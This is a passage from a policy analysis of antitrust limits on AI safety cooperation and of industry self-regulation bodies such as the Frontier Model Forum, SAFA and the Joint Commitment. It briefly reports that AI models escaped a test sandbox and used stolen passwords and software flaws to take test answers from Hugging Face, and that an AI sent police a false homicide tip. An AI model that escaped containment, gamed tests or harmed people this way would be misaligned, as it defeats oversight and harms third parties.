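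An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, covered the exchange of information to coordinate delays. The July bill also covers the agreements themselves. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Their separate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no action since it was introduced (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026).

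Official guidance could help sooner. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines on collaboration among competitors, but the agencies withdrew them as out of date in December 2024. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance between February and April 2026 (Abbott, 2026, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*). They were still working on it in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the guidance should cover.

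Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a specific plan, a procedure called a business review. The FTC offers something similar. Neither agency appears to have published an answer about joint AI safety work. Such reviews often take months, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer health-related requests within seven days.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about coordinating AI releases. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a new law creating a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another thought guidance would be easier to correct than a statute if the technology changed. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers may not represent antitrust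 lawyers in general.

Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wants guidance that courts should judge honest safety research under the rule of reason, and legislation to protect companies in court. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that guidance would not stop private lawsuits or state-law claims. Its authors helped shape the Banks-Schiff bill through their own institute, so they are not neutral. But they are right about the limits of guidance, because subscribers brought the September lawsuit and a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented it.

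### Sharing information about threats

Antitrust law is much more lenient toward some kinds of cooperation than others, so a single waiver for "safety" would cover both acts that are probably legal already and acts that courts might condemn outright. Sharing technical information about threats is among the least legally risky kinds. Banks and software companies once worried that exchanging details of cyberattacks would break antitrust law. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said it generally would not, and Congress added an explicit exemption the following year.

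An AI company could probably warn its competitors about a way to bypass their models' safeguards, or describe how a group of fraudulent accounts behaves. It should leave out prices, customer lists and release dates, because the companies could use that information to compete less. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests.

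The companies' lawyers have been more cautious. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, testified that its members had talked about how to identify distillation but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Antitrust law is probably not the only obstacle. An article in Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also get in the way, and companies may find it convenient to blame the law.

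Identifying an attacker is legally different from deciding together how to respond. If Anthropic tells OpenAI which accounts look fraudulent, OpenAI can investigate and decide for itself whether to block them. If all the companies agree to block everyone on a shared list, an innocent customer on that list could lose access to every leading model and might sue over a boycott. The Banks-Schiff bill would make sharing information legally safer, but it states that the part of its antitrust exemption that covers sharing does not permit boycotts.

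### A common safety test

Developers could also agree on a standard test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A court would probably judge this agreement under the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good argument that customers and governments need comparable results. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones already released.

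The antitrust risk comes from who writes the test and how much it costs. If a test costs $5 million and requires special equipment that only the largest developers own, a small company could argue that those developers chose it to keep others out, particularly if a cheaper test found the same faults. Open meetings, published reasons and independent experts would help to answer that complaint. So would a rule that keeps employees from judging a direct competitor's model, the kind of precaution that might have prevented the Hydrolevel affair.

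An industry body takes less legal risk by specifying which tests a model must pass than by setting how long a company must wait to release it. Required tests affect timing only as far as the testing requires, while a rule that nobody may release a model for three months, whatever the tests find, looks much more like an agreement to limit competition.

### Expelling a developer that breaks the rules

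Once a body has a standard, it could expel a developer that fails to meet it. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* makes this fairly safe legally if the developer loses only a vote, a badge and a place at meetings, and can still train models, rent computers and sell its products. But the developer might well accept expulsion rather than delay an important model by two months.

The legal risk rises with the strength of the penalty. A body could make expulsion much harsher by getting cloud companies to stop renting computers to expelled developers. That would resemble the alleged refusal to supply gas in *Radiant Burners*, and a court might condemn it outright. The risk would be greater still if a participating cloud company also sold its own AI models. Increasing the sanction s in the compliance condition makes a member more likely to obey, but it also makes harm to competition easier to prove.

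Suppliers and customers can reduce the antitrust risk by each deciding separately whether to deal with a developer. The industry body could publish the developer's test results, and a cloud company could then refuse the developer's business for reasons of its own. The decision would have to be independent in fact, since companies can't avoid the law by agreeing in private and announcing their decisions separately.

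A careful body would also tell the developer what it had done wrong, let it respond, and use judges who do not work for the developer's competitors. It would start with a milder penalty and offer a way to be readmitted. These steps would make the decision easier to defend, but the developer could release the model before they were finished.

The Banks-Schiff bill would not clearly solve this problem. Its sponsors' summary lists boycotts among the things that would remain illegal, but the bill's text rules them out only under the clause on sharing information, not under the clause on delays. If developers jointly cut off a company for breaking an agreed pause, they might argue that the penalty was part of the agreement, but they would be taking a considerable risk because the bill doesn't mention penalties.

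### A joint pause

An agreement to stop developing or releasing new models is the hardest to defend. Courts ordinarily condemn agreements among competitors to limit output, as they do price-fixing, because customers get less and usually pay more. Each company can lawfully pause by itself, but would then fall behind the others. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

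When AI developers agree to pause work over a safety concern, the legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause. Felstead describes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model stops work on it and tells the others, which then stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. There is little risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, but if they all sign a contract, a court could treat the contract as a plain agreement to limit output.

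In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. The features that make a pause believable, such as notices, inspections and penalties for cheating, also create written proof of an agreement.

The companies' best argument is probably that a pause triggered by a failed test is a kind of product standard. Every safety standard keeps some products off the market, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Allied Tube*, and customers benefit from knowing that a model is under control. This argument works fairly well for a specific model with a specific fault, but badly for a general slowdown, which would also hold back models that had passed every test. The companies would then be arguing that competition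 makes AI too dangerous, much as the engineers argued about buildings in 1978.

A court might still be more sympathetic to AI companies than it was to the engineers. Customers who want a safe bridge can pay for a better engineer, but no customer can avoid a catastrophe by choosing a more careful AI company. Felstead thinks judges might treat closely monitored pauses more charitably for this reason, but doubts a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out. Several of the Chamber's experts had more confidence in the rule of reason, although one questioned whether *Professional Engineers* allows courts to weigh safety against competition at all.

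A temporary limit on who can use a model raises the same problem. A developer may first want to give a few trusted partners a model that is good at hacking, so that they can repair their software before criminals get access. This achieves less if a competitor releases a similar model to everyone. The Just Security article argues that companies should be able to coordinate such releases, or agree to give the government more time for testing. Either step would temporarily limit output, and the Banks-Schiff bill would protect both if the companies could prove their purpose.

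Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold. A company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its competitors, so it would not need an antitrust exemption. But Congress would have to decide what counts as too dangerous, and Felstead sees no sign that such a law is close.

A US exemption also wouldn't change foreign law. Anthropic wants a pause to include leading developers in several countries, and the European Commission could investigate an agreement that affected customers in Europe, wherever the companies signed it. The Commission's antitrust chief seems unlikely to welcome such an agreement, judging by Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

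## The forums frontier AI companies have built and the powers they hold

Frontier AI companies have mostly limited their cooperation to sharing technical information and writing guidance, which carry the least antitrust risk. By December 2026, six of them belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an operating industry body, and three of those six were planning SAFA. Six companies had also signed a pledge at the White House, and a separate alliance of more than 120 organisations had proposed its own incident reporting system. The table shows what a company is expected to do under each arrangement and what happens if it doesn't.

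| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they undertake | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Share information, help write guidance | Nobody, as far as is known | None known |
| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic; others undecided | Meet standards for testing and incident reports | Outside auditors that SAFA certifies | Not set out |
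| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Run internal controls, hire an outside auditor | The company's staff, auditor and board | None announced |
| Open Secure AI Alliance (July 2026) | More than 120 organisations | Contribute tools; report incidents under a proposed scheme | Nobody, as far as is known | None known |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies, including those four. Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to making them safe and were willing to contribute to the Forum's work. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications* lists no announcement of a later member.

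The Forum's members fund it, and their representatives sit on its board. That need not make it weak, since the board of INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, also consists almost entirely of its members' chief executives. But INPO had inspectors in its members' plants from the start, and a federal agency could close those plants. The Forum has no inspectors, and no agency has similar power over its members.

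The Forum mostly produces guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and using outside assessors. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. This caution is reasonable because experts still disagree about which tests work. But companies can't really violate preliminary guidance, so the Forum would need firmer rules before it could enforce anything.

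The closest thing to an obligation is the Forum's information-sharing agreement, announced in March 2025 and signed by all its members. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and dangerous abilities that developers discover. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026 and a brief on distillation a week later. But its director told Congress that members had discussed how to identify distillation, not how to counter it.

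Each member benefits from the others' warnings whether or not it contributes its own. It may prefer to keep an embarrassing flaw to itself, and the others can't easily tell when it does. They could stop sharing with a company that never contributed, relying on reciprocity as utilities did before the 2003 blackout, but that company would then be less able to protect its users.

The Forum does not appear to have published any rule that lets it suspend, expel or fine a member. Its internal rules may allow expulsion, as many associations' rules do. An expelled developer would lose the warnings and its place at meetings but could still train and sell models.

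### From a federal watchdog to a private one

SAFA began as a plan for a body with government authority. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted to the safety problems it found, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). They had little idea what the government would ask for next time, so a standing body with written tests looked attractive.

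On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a board of independent technical experts that would review the most powerful models before release, under federal oversight. He compared it to FINRA and wanted industry to provide most of the funding, which he said would need to be "substantial" to attract good experts and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the plan.

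The Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. By 20 July the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet reviewed it himself. Claims Journal reports that the proposal left open how to fund the regulator, which tests it would use and what the SEC would do. The SEC's expertise is in areas such as share trading, and it knows very little about whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

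The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan reports that the order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026) gives a fuller account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* and attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted the government to back a common set of rules, but the White House then told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

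The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that AI companies were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body does not appear to have launched by early December.

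Between July and September, the plan lost the kind of public regulator that gives FINRA most of its power over its members. It still had the industry's money, expertise and wish for common standards. An executive order might not have been enough either, because FINRA and NERC both got their power to punish from Congress.

### What SAFA would do

李 lists four tasks for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The last task could be more useful than it sounds, because a promise to test a model thoroughly means little until someone specifies which tests, who runs them and how long before release.

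Certifying auditors could give SAFA some real power, though over the auditors and not the developers. An auditor that overlooked a client's failings could lose its certificate and then its other clients. SAFA could impose that penalty without losing a member or any dues. But the certificate would be valuable only if developers had to use certified auditors, or if customers and insurers insisted that they do so.

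SAFA's planners were still deciding whether it should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had enough resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted SAFA to run additional tests. They had not settled how the two organisations would divide the work. If SAFA ran its own tests, it would no longer depend on a developer's account of its model, so it would be more likely to detect a breach. SAFA's members would also be paying the salaries of staff who might delay their products.

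Membership was undecided too. The planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, in the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks SAFA would write. Its founders would therefore influence which of their competitors had to be tested. A low threshold could burden small developers, while a high one could leave a dangerous model untested. In either case, an excluded company might suspect the founders of serving their own interests, as the steel companies did when they packed the vote on plastic pipes.

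The companies had also approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming the body's chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan was a White House adviser on AI until June 2026 and previously a partner at the investment firm a16z. Other names under discussion for senior posts included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who led science policy in the Biden White House. For scientific adviser, the group was considering Beth Barnes, who founded the non-profit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who also advises CAISI. The group had not yet contacted everyone under consideration.

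Who could dismiss an industry body's chief executive matters more than the hearing a well-known one might get in Washington. If three companies fund the body and choose its board, a chief executive who criticises one of them needs the support of the other two to keep the job. FINRA's chief executive is safer because people from outside the industry hold half the seats on its board. Nobody has said publicly how SAFA would choose its board.

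Reporters learned most of these details from unnamed people familiar with the talks, and the plan may have changed since September. Still, they mentioned no penalty for a company that released a model without the required tests, which is revealing because the planners were already discussing who should run SAFA.

### The Joint Commitment

Five days after the report on SAFA, a larger group of companies made a weaker commitment. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

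The one-page text asks each company to set up four layers of controls. The first is internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially for cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

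The companies also promised to keep their models from trying to "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). They had recent incidents in mind. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models then used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to take the test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also reported incidents.

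The outside auditor has to assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Responsible Care's auditors were similarly limited, since they certified a chemical company's management practices and not its pollution. The company also chooses its own auditor, and there is no common standard yet for what the auditor must examine, though SAFA might eventually supply one.

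The four layers also don't require the company to share the audit results with the other signatories, the government or the public. The auditor reports to the board. INPO, by contrast, showed every plant's rating to all the chief executives, so a careless executive had to face the people whose businesses an accident would damage.

The board committee may still help. At Peach Bottom, INPO warned the company's executives for years but made progress only after INPO's president wrote to a special committee of the board. An AI auditor with direct access to directors could likewise bypass a chief executive who did not want to listen. This would be harder at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

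Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He also described it as "almost like a constitution, in a way", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the document, it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

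A moral obligation can have some influence on a company, because employees, journalists and investors can quote the document when the company ignores it, and a company that sells to banks and hospitals has a reputation to protect. But AI companies' voluntary promises to the White House since 2023 had mixed results. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these promises. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, and the average was slightly above 50 percent. The scores could be too low, since some companies may have kept promises without publishing proof, and outsiders could not check because there was no auditor and no duty to report.

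Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the Joint Commitment after objecting to the draft executive order. The simplest explanation is that the commitment required much less. Self-regulation often involves this trade-off. A body can attract nearly every company if it has no penalties, but serious penalties may limit its initial membership to companies that already intended to behave well.

### A duty to report incidents

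The administration became stricter within weeks. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a government task force on AI, responded that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this process "is not optional" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

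That is stricter than the Joint Commitment, whose four layers do not require a company to report an incident to anyone outside the company. But a task force's statement can't by itself create a legal duty, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident. The government does have other ways to act against a developer. In June, Anthropic had to switch off two models because of export controls.

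An AI company therefore has good reason to take the statement seriously. But this pressure is hard to predict, and the company cannot look up the penalty in advance or appeal to an independent judge. The companies wanted a standards body partly to avoid this uncertainty.

Reporting can also be expensive. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. If no one outside a company notices its model misbehaving, the company may decide that silence is safer. NERC addresses this by auditing companies and reducing fines for those that report themselves. An AI industry body that can't impose fines can't offer that incentive, and one without inspectors is unlikely to discover what a company has hidden.

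Companies' disclosures so far are encouraging, because the incidents were seriously embarrassing and at least some of the companies came forward themselves. But the disclosures do not show how many other incidents went unreported. Hugging Face could in principle have found traces of the break-in on its own servers, but nobody outside a developer can see a model misbehave in a test that never reaches the internet.

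### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a different group of companies, has proposed its own answer to the reporting problem. It formed on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, with roughly two dozen founding members. A week later it had more than 120, including Intel, Visa and BlackRock, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Many members use AI or sell security software but do not build frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

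Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of the Alliance's proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would report AI security incidents, misbehaving AI agents and near misses through a confidential channel. The Alliance would analyse the reports, notify anyone affected and point out failures that recurred across its membership. It would base its recommendations on these reports rather than on software vendors' advice. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the draft in August and invited comments.

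INPO does much the same for nuclear plants. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because they can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Companies are more willing to report near misses when the reports are confidential.

SAFE's biggest weakness is that neither OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face, nor Anthropic, which disclosed similar incidents on 31 July, had joined by early August. Hugging Face helped write the proposal but can report only what it sees from its own side. The Alliance's members also contribute software, such as Microsoft's toolkit for finding risks in AI systems. A company can adopt such tools because they are useful, even if nobody would punish it for refusing.

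If all these plans went ahead, a developer could face four separate incident-reporting arrangements, run by the Frontier Model Forum, SAFA, the Alliance and the government. Some overlap is harmless, because a software maker and a police department need different information. But a developer could join the arrangement that required the least information and advertise that it shared its incidents responsibly.

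### The case for letting the companies begin

Supporters of self-regulation mostly argue that the alternative is to wait. Trump opposes new AI regulation, and Congress is divided. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI. SAFA's founders, by contrast, hoped to open within about six months of Hassabis's proposal. NERC took 28 months to get from the first large data-centre disconnection in Virginia to a proposed rule. That was fast for NERC, but an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time.

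Industry bodies also have an advantage in expertise. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models because they were so complex. The companies employ many of the people who understand the models best and own the computers needed to test them. An industry body could also pay salaries that a government agency can't match, as Hassabis suggested. But INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other members would be harder to copy. A utility could let another utility's maintenance manager walk through its plant because the two companies did not compete for customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer who inspected an unreleased Google model could learn a great deal of commercial value.

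Zuckerberg described the Joint Commitment as "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) also considers it in many ways a positive step, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. A voluntary body can find out which tests are practical before a legislature makes them compulsory, and it can correct a bad standard more quickly.

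NERC's history gives this argument some support, because its voluntary policies gave FERC a starting point when the rules became mandatory. SAFA could do the same for a future AI regulator. But NERC's voluntary period lasted nearly four decades and ended only after the 2003 blackout.

### The case against

NERC's early years also support the critics, because its founding made a federal reliability law look less necessary. The AI companies' pledges could have the same effect, even if everyone who signs them is sincere. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

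Other critics doubt that companies will police themselves when so much money is at stake. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the harm from AI required "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the competition that pushes developers to take risks.

Pascal's point about competition is the most serious. A member that expects a rival to release a similar model next week can skip SAFA's tests, and the worst penalty anyone has described so far is bad publicity. It can also resign and say it prefers its own safety programme. In the compliance condition, b might include easier sales to cautious customers, but c includes lost business in a market where a new model can quickly become outdated. SAFA may therefore work well for measures that are easy to adopt,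 such as a common format for incident reports, but fail when safety requires a long delay.

Smaller developers worry about the opposite problem, that the rules will be too effective against them. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needed guardrails but questioned "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Open-model developers have similar fears, and would find some rules especially hard to meet because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

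A voluntary standard can still become a barrier to start-ups if large customers buy only products that meet it, because Google can afford the tests more easily than a start-up can. SAFA could reduce this problem by basing its fees on company size and giving small and open-model developers seats on the committees that write the tests. The founders would then have to share control with companies that might vote for weaker rules, and reaching agreement would take longer.

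If the rules left out smaller developers and applied only to the three founders, a careful founder could lose customers to a company that had promised nothing. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot did not help found SAFA or sign the Joint Commitment, and an American industry body would have little leverage over it.

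## Where binding power over frontier AI developers could come from

SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, has no known way to punish a member. The table shows where older bodies and programmes got their power and how far they went in using it.

| Body or programme | Source of sanction | Who checks | Government backstop | Can a member leave? | Strongest sanction used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
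| SWIFT's security programme | Other banks and bank supervisors | Internal or outside assessors | Bank supervisors | Only by giving up the network | Disclosure to supervisors and other banks |
| NERC | Federal law | Regional entities | FERC | Only by giving up the regulated business | Fines, including $10 million in 2019 |
| Browser makers' root programmes | Control of the lists of trusted issuers | Outside auditors and readers of public logs | None | Only by giving up public certificates | Removal from the lists |
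| MANRS | Reputation | Staff and volunteers' tests | None | Yes | Publication of poor scores |
| INPO | Peer pressure and insurance premiums | Visiting teams, partly from other utilities | NRC | Yes, but none has | Lowest rating and a letter to directors |
| Responsible Care | Threat of expulsion | Members themselves, then outside auditors | Environmental and workplace regulators | Yes | None known in its first decade |
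| FINRA | Federal law | FINRA's examiners | SEC | Only by closing the brokerage business | Expulsion |

NERC, FINRA and the browser makers can each take away something that a company could not protect by resigning. A utility could have formally left INPO, but it would still have faced the NRC. A developer that left SAFA would keep its models, computers and most of its customers, so SAFA would have to get its power over developers from someone else.

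### A pause commitment that its author could amend

Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 and now relies on published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

One reason Anthropic gave was that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would be less able to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that tests for dangerous abilities had proved harder to interpret than it had expected, so it often could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous. Its other reasons were that the government had done little to regulate AI, and that some of the strictest safeguards in the old policy might be out of reach for one company acting alone.

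These reasons are plausible, but a company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals could give the same ones. Keeping the promise became harder as competitors improved. Nobody outside Anthropic could penalize it for breaking the promise, and it could change the policy without the consent of a regulator, a customer or another developer.

OpenAI has also promised to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" risk level in its safety policy. After two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, several outside experts thought the models might have reached that level, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of the month. It shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved, but it still decided for itself whether its promise applied.

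Many people in the industry seem to want an outside enforcer. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement that month asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI progress. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted someone neutral to verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules.

### What the law would add

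California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to explain how the framework takes account of industry standards. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Under these laws, companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*.

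SB 53 could give an industry body's standards limited legal force. If SAFA's members copied its testing standard into their California frameworks, the attorney general could act against any member that ignored it. But a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop SAFA's standard before an inconvenient test. Even if it were caught ignoring a standard still in its framework, a $1 million penalty would be trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

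The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it must still obey the Act. An industry body could contribute to a later version of the code, but the Commission would decide which developers to penalize.

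The heads of the three companies behind SAFA have publicly asked for stronger powers than their planned body is known to have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block models from the start, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Hassabis proposed reviews that would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling a model. Altman suggested an American-led international forum that would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries and companies comply.

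Congress had three major bills before it by early December, and none would create an AI equivalent of FINRA. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

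Private bodies could still have a role in testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent verification organisations, and SAFA's planned standards for auditors might help the government choose them. SAFA itself would have trouble qualifying as independent if developers ran it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also allows for private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. They would resemble NERC's regional entities. But if developers could choose their evaluator, the most lenient one might attract the most business.

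Consumer and AI safety groups want less reliance on the industry. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, they urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory. They objected that companies decide how much to reveal when transparency is voluntary. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) likewise wanted the law to require independent monitors at every company, including those that had not volunteered.

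None of the bills is close to becoming law. The original FRONTIER Act proposed audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its Republican co-leader has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

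The White House's Super Intelligence Force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Six of them had already promised to do this in the Joint Commitment, but without a deadline. The deadline makes it easier to see which developers have failed to comply, but it does not create a penalty for missing it.

### Suppliers with a stake in the developers

Cloud companies could in principle enforce safety standards by cutting off AI developers that violate them, much as browser makers stop trusting certificates from issuers that break their rules. A developer that rents its computers could not train its next model or serve customers with its current one after losing access to them.

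But a browser maker loses little by dropping a certificate issuer, while a cloud company that disconnected Anthropic or OpenAI would lose a huge customer and damage its own investment. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic and rent computers to it. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

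Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models too, so a developer could accuse them of using safety as an excuse to take its customers. Also, no outside cloud company could disconnect Google, which trains its models on chips it designed, in its own data centres. Anthropic would have little reason to accept a penalty that could shut it down but barely affect Google.

Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, but developers can keep using the chips they already have, so withholding new ones would do more to slow a developer's next model than to stop its current one. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, might seem more neutral because it sells no AI models, but it makes chips for designers such as Nvidia and cannot easily withhold them from one developer. Governments have been more willing to control the supply. For example, the United States restricts exports of advanced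 chips to China, though for national security reasons, not because a developer failed a safety test.

### What customers might insist on

Business customers have already made one voluntary audit almost compulsory. Many refuse to buy from a software company without a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses how well the company protects customer data. Banks and hospitals could similarly ask AI developers for proof that they meet SAFA's standards, and a developer that left SAFA might then lose sales.

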